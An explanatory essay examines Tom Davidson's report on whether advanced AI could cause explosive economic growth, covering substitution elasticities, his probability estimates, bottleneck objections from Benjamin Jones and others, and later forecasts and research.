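The important number is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Below 1, a fixed number of workers can produce only so much, no matter how much capital they have. Above 1, there is no such ceiling. The figures below come from the standard formula, with equal weight on capital and labor and one unit of labor throughout:

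output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1)/elasticity

| Units of capital | Output with elasticity 0.5 | Output with elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2,550 |

An elasticity above 1 is a weaker requirement than having AI robots like Davidson's, which could replace every worker with the same amount of capital. It allows each replacement to take steadily more capital, such as one unit for the first worker, two for the second and three for the third.

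Davidson also considers an elasticity of exactly 1, which describes the past century fairly well. In that case, whether growth accelerates depends on capital's share of income, now about 40%. With φ at −2, growth accelerates only if capital's share divided by the share going to everything else is above 3. That ratio is now 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. To push it above 3, capital's share would have to rise above 75% in both production and research, so partial automation would have to be extensive before growth began to accelerate. If AI took over all the work, capital's share would be about 90% and the ratio would be 9.

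Davidson thinks capital's share could pass 75% by the end of the century, but the trend he cites is too slow for that. The share rose by only about five percentage points in 20 years, and at that pace the 35 points needed to reach 75% would take about 140 years.

The effect on growth also depends on which work AI takes over. In a review of the economics of AI, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did the research, while automating research alone might not. Likewise, in Davidson's equations, if AI can replace workers only in research, growth keeps accelerating only when φ is above zero, and the estimate for the whole American economy is far below zero. Davidson still expects fully automated research to be enough in practice, because working out how to automate the remaining jobs is itself research.

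Some models give much faster growth even when AI has no effect on the pace of invention. Davidson cites one by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers gradually take over all human work and growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year. All these results assume that no essential task holds the rest of the economy back. Davidson thinks explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks, but not a perfect substitute for people.

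### Growth without such AI

Davidson expects growth to slow if AI of this kind does not arrive. According to the theory he finds most convincing, semi-endogenous growth, incomes have risen steadily since 1900 because a growing number of researchers made up for ideas getting harder to find. He thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth was the ultimate reason incomes kept growing exponentially.

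The number of researchers cannot keep growing as fast as it has if population growth slows as the United Nations projects, because the share of people who work in research cannot rise forever. With a φ of −2.1, technology grows about a third as fast as the number of researchers. If that number grew by 3% a year, technology would improve by about 1% a year. If it grew by only 0.5%, technology would improve by about 0.16%.

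Davidson looked for a theory in which incomes keep growing at about 2% a year even as population growth slows, and had trouble finding one. In most models, growth stays perfectly steady only if some number has exactly the right value, and a slight change makes growth explode or fade away. The best exception he found was a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms keep appearing and spread research spending more thinly, just fast enough to prevent an explosion. Davidson doubts this model, partly because it implies that banning new firms would send output to infinity. He still thinks there is about a 25% chance that frontier income per person will keep growing at roughly 2% a year until 2100, even if population growth slows.

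## Davidson's probabilities and the objections to them

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10% in the conclusion of his report and at about 30% in an appendix. The first figure is a lower bound, which he got by multiplying two minimums. He thought there was more than a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and more than a one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. The second figure comes from his best guesses, and he warns that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%.

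The figures also refer to different events. The main report's figure is for GWP growing by more than 30% a year, while the appendix's is for GWP per person growing that fast for more than ten years, which would make the average person about 14 times richer. The appendix gives the higher probability even though its condition is harder to meet, so the main report's 10% was a very cautious lower bound.

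### How he reaches 30%

For his estimate, Davidson needed a definite kind of AI. He chose a virtual worker, meaning AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. He expected such AI to develop the necessary robots quickly. The calculation uses four guesses:

1. There is a 45% chance that a virtual worker arrives by 2080.
2. If it does, there is an 80% chance that AI of this kind tends to drive explosive growth.
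3. If it has that tendency, there is a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck gets in the way.
4. If no virtual worker arrives, there is a 2% chance of explosive growth anyway.

The first three probabilities multiply to 27%. The last adds 2% of the remaining 55%, or about one percentage point. Davidson rounds the total of 28% to 30%.

For the second guess, he began with the 80% weight he puts on theories in which new ideas are the main source of growth. He raised it to 90% because several rival theories also predict explosive growth, then lowered it to 80% because no model has been tested on an economy where machines can replace everyone. He included the 2% to allow for causes nobody has thought of and for technologies such as running copies of human minds on computers, though he would also accept 5–10%.

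| Growth in GWP per person before 2100 | Davidson's figure | His guesses multiplied out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than 10 years | 30% | 28% |
| Above 5% for more than 20 years, but never explosive | 8% | 7% |
| Between 1.5% and 5% on average | 25% | 25% |
| Below 1.5% on average | 40% | 40% |

The last column is a reconstruction based partly on his other guesses, such as a 65% chance that growth falls below 1.5% if AI of this kind never arrives and nothing else causes an explosion. His own figures add up to 103% because he rounded each one separately. So in 2021 he thought a slowdown was the most likely outcome.

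### When the AI arrives

Davidson set the deadline at 2080 because in his models growth could take a few decades to climb to 30%. He thought the climb would take only years, which would leave more time for the AI to arrive. He averaged three sources to get a probability for 2080.

| Source | Chance by 2080 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate of when the necessary computing becomes affordable | 50% | 0.70 | 35% |
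| Surveys of AI experts | 45% | 0.15 | 7% |
| Davidson's earlier report, based on comparable developments in history | 15% | 0.15 | 2% |

These add up to 44%, which he rounds to 45%. The 50% is his own pessimistic reading of Cotra's framework. Her best guess was 70%, with a range of 40% to 90%. With 70% in the first row, the average would be 58%, and the probability of explosive growth would be about 36% instead of 28%.

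Forecasters now expect such AI much sooner. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a threshold close to Davidson's virtual worker. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming it happens this century. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

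Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 is now 90% and Davidson's other guesses stay the same. The probability of explosive growth is then 54%. Even if the virtual worker were certain, the probability would rise only to 60%, because the second and third guesses multiply to 60%. Faster progress in AI has made the argument about economics more important, since less of the doubt is now about whether the AI will exist.

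### Early signs in the economic data

If growth were about to rise tenfold, some part of the economy should presumably be growing very fast already. British manufacturing was growing much faster than the rest of the economy before the industrial revolution was visible in national output. The economist William Nordhaus looked for comparable signs in American data, on the hypothesis that fast productivity growth in information technology would cause explosive growth. He ran seven tests, on variables such as wages, productivity, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital. Five suggested that the economy was not moving towards explosive growth. The other two suggested that it was, but so slowly that it would not get there until around 2100. Data on the IT sector alone were slightly more favorable to the hypothesis, but still did not point to explosive growth within a few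 decades.

Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but it hardly changed his view of 2050–2100. He did not know how much warning such tests should give. The data describe the economy as of 2014, so they are now poor evidence about AI.

Weak early signs might also be normal. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that when every task depends on the others, automating the last few adds the most to output, because each removes one of the few remaining obstacles. If another 1% of all tasks were automated every year, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, then by their formula automation would add about 2% to output in the first year, 4% once half the tasks were automated, and 23% when going from 90% to 91%. An economy like this would pass Nordhaus's tests very late, which also makes the prediction hard to check in advance.

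### Tasks that AI cannot do

Davidson uses the example of making a cheese sandwich to explain the underlying problem. Somebody has to make the bread, make the cheese and put the two together. If machines speed up only the first two steps, the third still limits how fast sandwiches are made. The same thing has happened to whole economies. As farming became more productive, food got cheap and farming shrank to a small share of output, so further progress on farms now barely affects total growth.

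In a 2017 model, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones show that a single essential task that is hard to automate can limit growth in the whole economy. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, also reviewed the final version of Davidson's report. He praised its balance but thought 30% growth very unlikely, mostly because of such bottlenecks. He notes that an Illinois farmer used one machine to harvest 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018, and that such feats have a modest effect on GDP. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, while American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

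Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson repeated the calculation with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two-thirds and got a fourfold increase. Even a fourfold increase amounts to little more than five years of 30% growth, which falls short of the ten-year test in Davidson's own appendix.

Much depends on how many tasks are left for people. The table below applies Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, in which automated tasks become practically free and all workers move to the remaining ones.

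| Share of tasks left for people | Elasticity ⅓ | Elasticity ½ | Elasticity ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times today's output | 4 times | 8 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 10% | 32 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 5% | 89 times | 400 times | 8,000 times |

Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output by about 14. AI that leaves a quarter of tasks to people might or might not raise output that much, while AI that leaves a tenth would raise it well beyond that, even at the lowest elasticity shown. Jones's 50% is below every figure here, because moving all the workers into half the tasks would by itself double output. He must have assumed that they cannot all move. However, the assumption that AI is "practically free" is too favorable to AI. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million human-equivalent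 workers.

Davidson accepts that, for this reason, AI could become very impressive without causing explosive growth, but he doubts that this is the most likely outcome. AI could help to automate the remaining tasks, or to reorganise production so that they are no longer needed. People may always want human carers, athletes and priests, but a group without that preference could grow explosively on its own, and countries would be reluctant to let their spending on automated goods such as weapons shrink to almost nothing. Even if carers eventually became the bottleneck, output of everything else could soar for years before care made up most of the economy.

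Jones has a further objection, which applies even if AI can do every task. AI can replace the driver of a car, but more self-driving cars will not get anyone across town faster, and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel needs a better vehicle, which somebody has to invent. Davidson replies that AI workers could switch to research once people had enough of the existing services. They might find a way to extend life by centuries, which people would presumably pay a great deal for.

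Jones returned to AI's role in research in an April 2026 talk for the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development*, and was more hopeful about AI's creativity than he had been in his review. Human researchers know a shrinking share of all knowledge and do worse the further they stray from their own field, whereas AI is trained on work from every field. One Google DeepMind system proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew. But somebody still has to make a promising material and find out whether it is useful. Jones therefore says that anyone forecasting AI's effect on research has to specify what share of the tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow down the rest.

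### Other bottlenecks

Davidson lists other things that could slow growth, including regulation, the mining and transport of materials, experiments that take time, and people's slowness to adapt. He puts the chance that something like this prevents explosive growth at 25%, but he based that estimate on "very little research", so it is probably the least well-supported number in the calculation.

Davidson gives brief reasons for optimism. Some businesses and biological populations already grow by 30% a year. Removing bottlenecks would also be so profitable that one country willing to do it would be enough. Simple arithmetic gives this last point some support. If a region with 5% of world output grew by 40% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, world growth would pass 30% after about 13 years (this example is not Davidson's). By then, however, the region's economy would be more than 70 times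 its original size. It would need chips, energy and raw materials on that scale, and other countries might refuse to sell them.

Jones doubts that governments would allow so much disruption. Airlines and pilots would fight anything that made aeroplanes obsolete, and doctors and lawyers would resist being replaced. Most people live in countries that have failed to adopt existing technologies. Some research also can't be hurried. For example, if an AI needed a bigger particle collider to choose between its theories, it would have to wait for one to be built.

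Erdil and Besiroglu discuss these obstacles in much more detail than Davidson. On regulation, they point to Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving, but its industrial technology spread anyway. They expect controls on AI to be about as leaky as those on nuclear weapons, because the incentives to cheat are strong. On resources, they estimate that built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, and that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. A hundredfold expansion might therefore be possible, which is enough for 17 or 18 years of growth at 30%. This shows there is room for the growth, but not that anyone could build the mines, power stations and factories quickly enough.

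They judged five of their nine counterarguments unlikely to block explosive growth and the other four very unlikely. They still concluded that explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not, given AI that can do nearly all human work. Small risks add up, so five independent obstacles that each had a 15% chance of blocking explosive growth would together block it more often than not. The real obstacles are not independent, because AI clever enough to overcome one could probably overcome others, so the combined risk is lower than this calculation suggests.

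Their even odds are close to Davidson's estimate, although their paper makes the gap look larger. Davidson's 30% already includes the chance that sufficiently advanced AI isn't developed, but they describe it as the probability of explosive growth if such AI is developed. The comparable figure is 60%, and Davidson said he would have picked about 75% if he had chosen it directly. They also wrote that anything below 20% would be unreasonably low. In a separate debate, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy gave a 10–20% chance of growth of at least 20% a year over about a decade once AI is in use throughout the economy, and Besiroglu gave 65%. Clancy and Besiroglu were looking at much the same models, so they disagree largely about how far to trust them.

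### How long the growth would have to last

Davidson and Jones disagree partly about how long explosive growth would last. Jones calculated that 25 years of 30% growth would make people roughly 1,000 times richer, which he found very hard to imagine. He also disliked the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and could do so again, because ancient growth was so close to zero that the multiple could be almost anything. Measured in percentage points, growth has historically risen by about three, far less than the 27 needed to reach 30%.

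Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument, but kept it as a reply to people who dismiss 30% growth out of hand. He also suggested a route to 30% growth that needs fewer inventions. The world's average income is around $10,000 a year, and some people already spend $1 million a year. If AI gave everyone that standard of living within 18 years, income would grow by about 30% a year. Jones answered that poor countries are mostly poor because of problems such as corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no account of how AI would solve those.

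By the end of the exchange, Jones conceded that 30% growth seemed more plausible if it lasted only about a decade, which is roughly what Davidson's appendix requires. Another reviewer, the economist Anton Korinek, raised the possibility that AI systems and robots could be consumers. Davidson thought 30% growth could last longer if their consumption was counted as well as people's.

Such growth would also be less meaningful for the people living through it. Even without AI consumers, GWP is hard to define. Korinek's co-author Philip Trammell told Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity". Statisticians weight different goods by their prices, and there is no obvious way to do that when many of the goods are new. Two people could therefore agree about what AI will do to the physical world and still disagree about whether GWP will grow by 30%.

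### What Davidson and others have said since

By 2023, Davidson seems to have expected the AI much sooner than he did in 2021, so the 2021 probabilities are not a guide to what he thinks now. A section of his 2023 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy*, is headed "Hard to avoid AGI by 2060". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a looser term than virtual worker, but the heading still differs sharply from his earlier estimate of 45% by 2080.

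He has since moved to Forethought, a research organisation, where he mostly studies how quickly AI could improve itself. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, chip design and chip production. In November 2025 Davidson told James Pethokoukis, on the podcast *Faster, Please!*, that the main idea of the 2021 report still applied "if we can manufacture human minds or human-equivalent minds in any way". Better software is the fastest way to do this, because it needs no new factories. He cited an estimate that running the same AI system becomes 10 to 1,000 times cheaper every year. If AI did the research, each improvement would allow more AI researchers to work on the next.

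This loop avoids many of the physical bottlenecks in making AI workers, but not the ones those workers would face in mines, hospitals or building sites. Davidson takes up those later bottlenecks with Will MacAskill in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* They discuss an "industrial explosion" that begins with AI directing human workers and moves on to machines that build more of themselves. They also consider the case for a physical economy that doubles every week, which is far faster than 30% growth a year. Davidson still writes about bottlenecks, and Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page lists a September 2026 article whose title says a shortage of data will slow an intelligence explosion but won't prevent one.

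Erdil and Besiroglu have also become more confident about growth. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, they expected an economy that doubles every year or two, although they put the necessary AI in 2045 or later and rejected an intelligence explosion. By then they had founded a company that aims to automate all work, which gave them a commercial interest in predicting such growth. But their position shows that explosive growth need not depend on the software loop that Davidson now emphasises.

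The most concrete recent estimate comes from Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving. He used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to work out how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labor were free. In an interview with Forethought, he estimated that it would double roughly every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. His analysis covers materials and machinery better than anything in Davidson's report. But free labor is a very large assumption, and the analysis does not answer Jones's objection about unautomated tasks.
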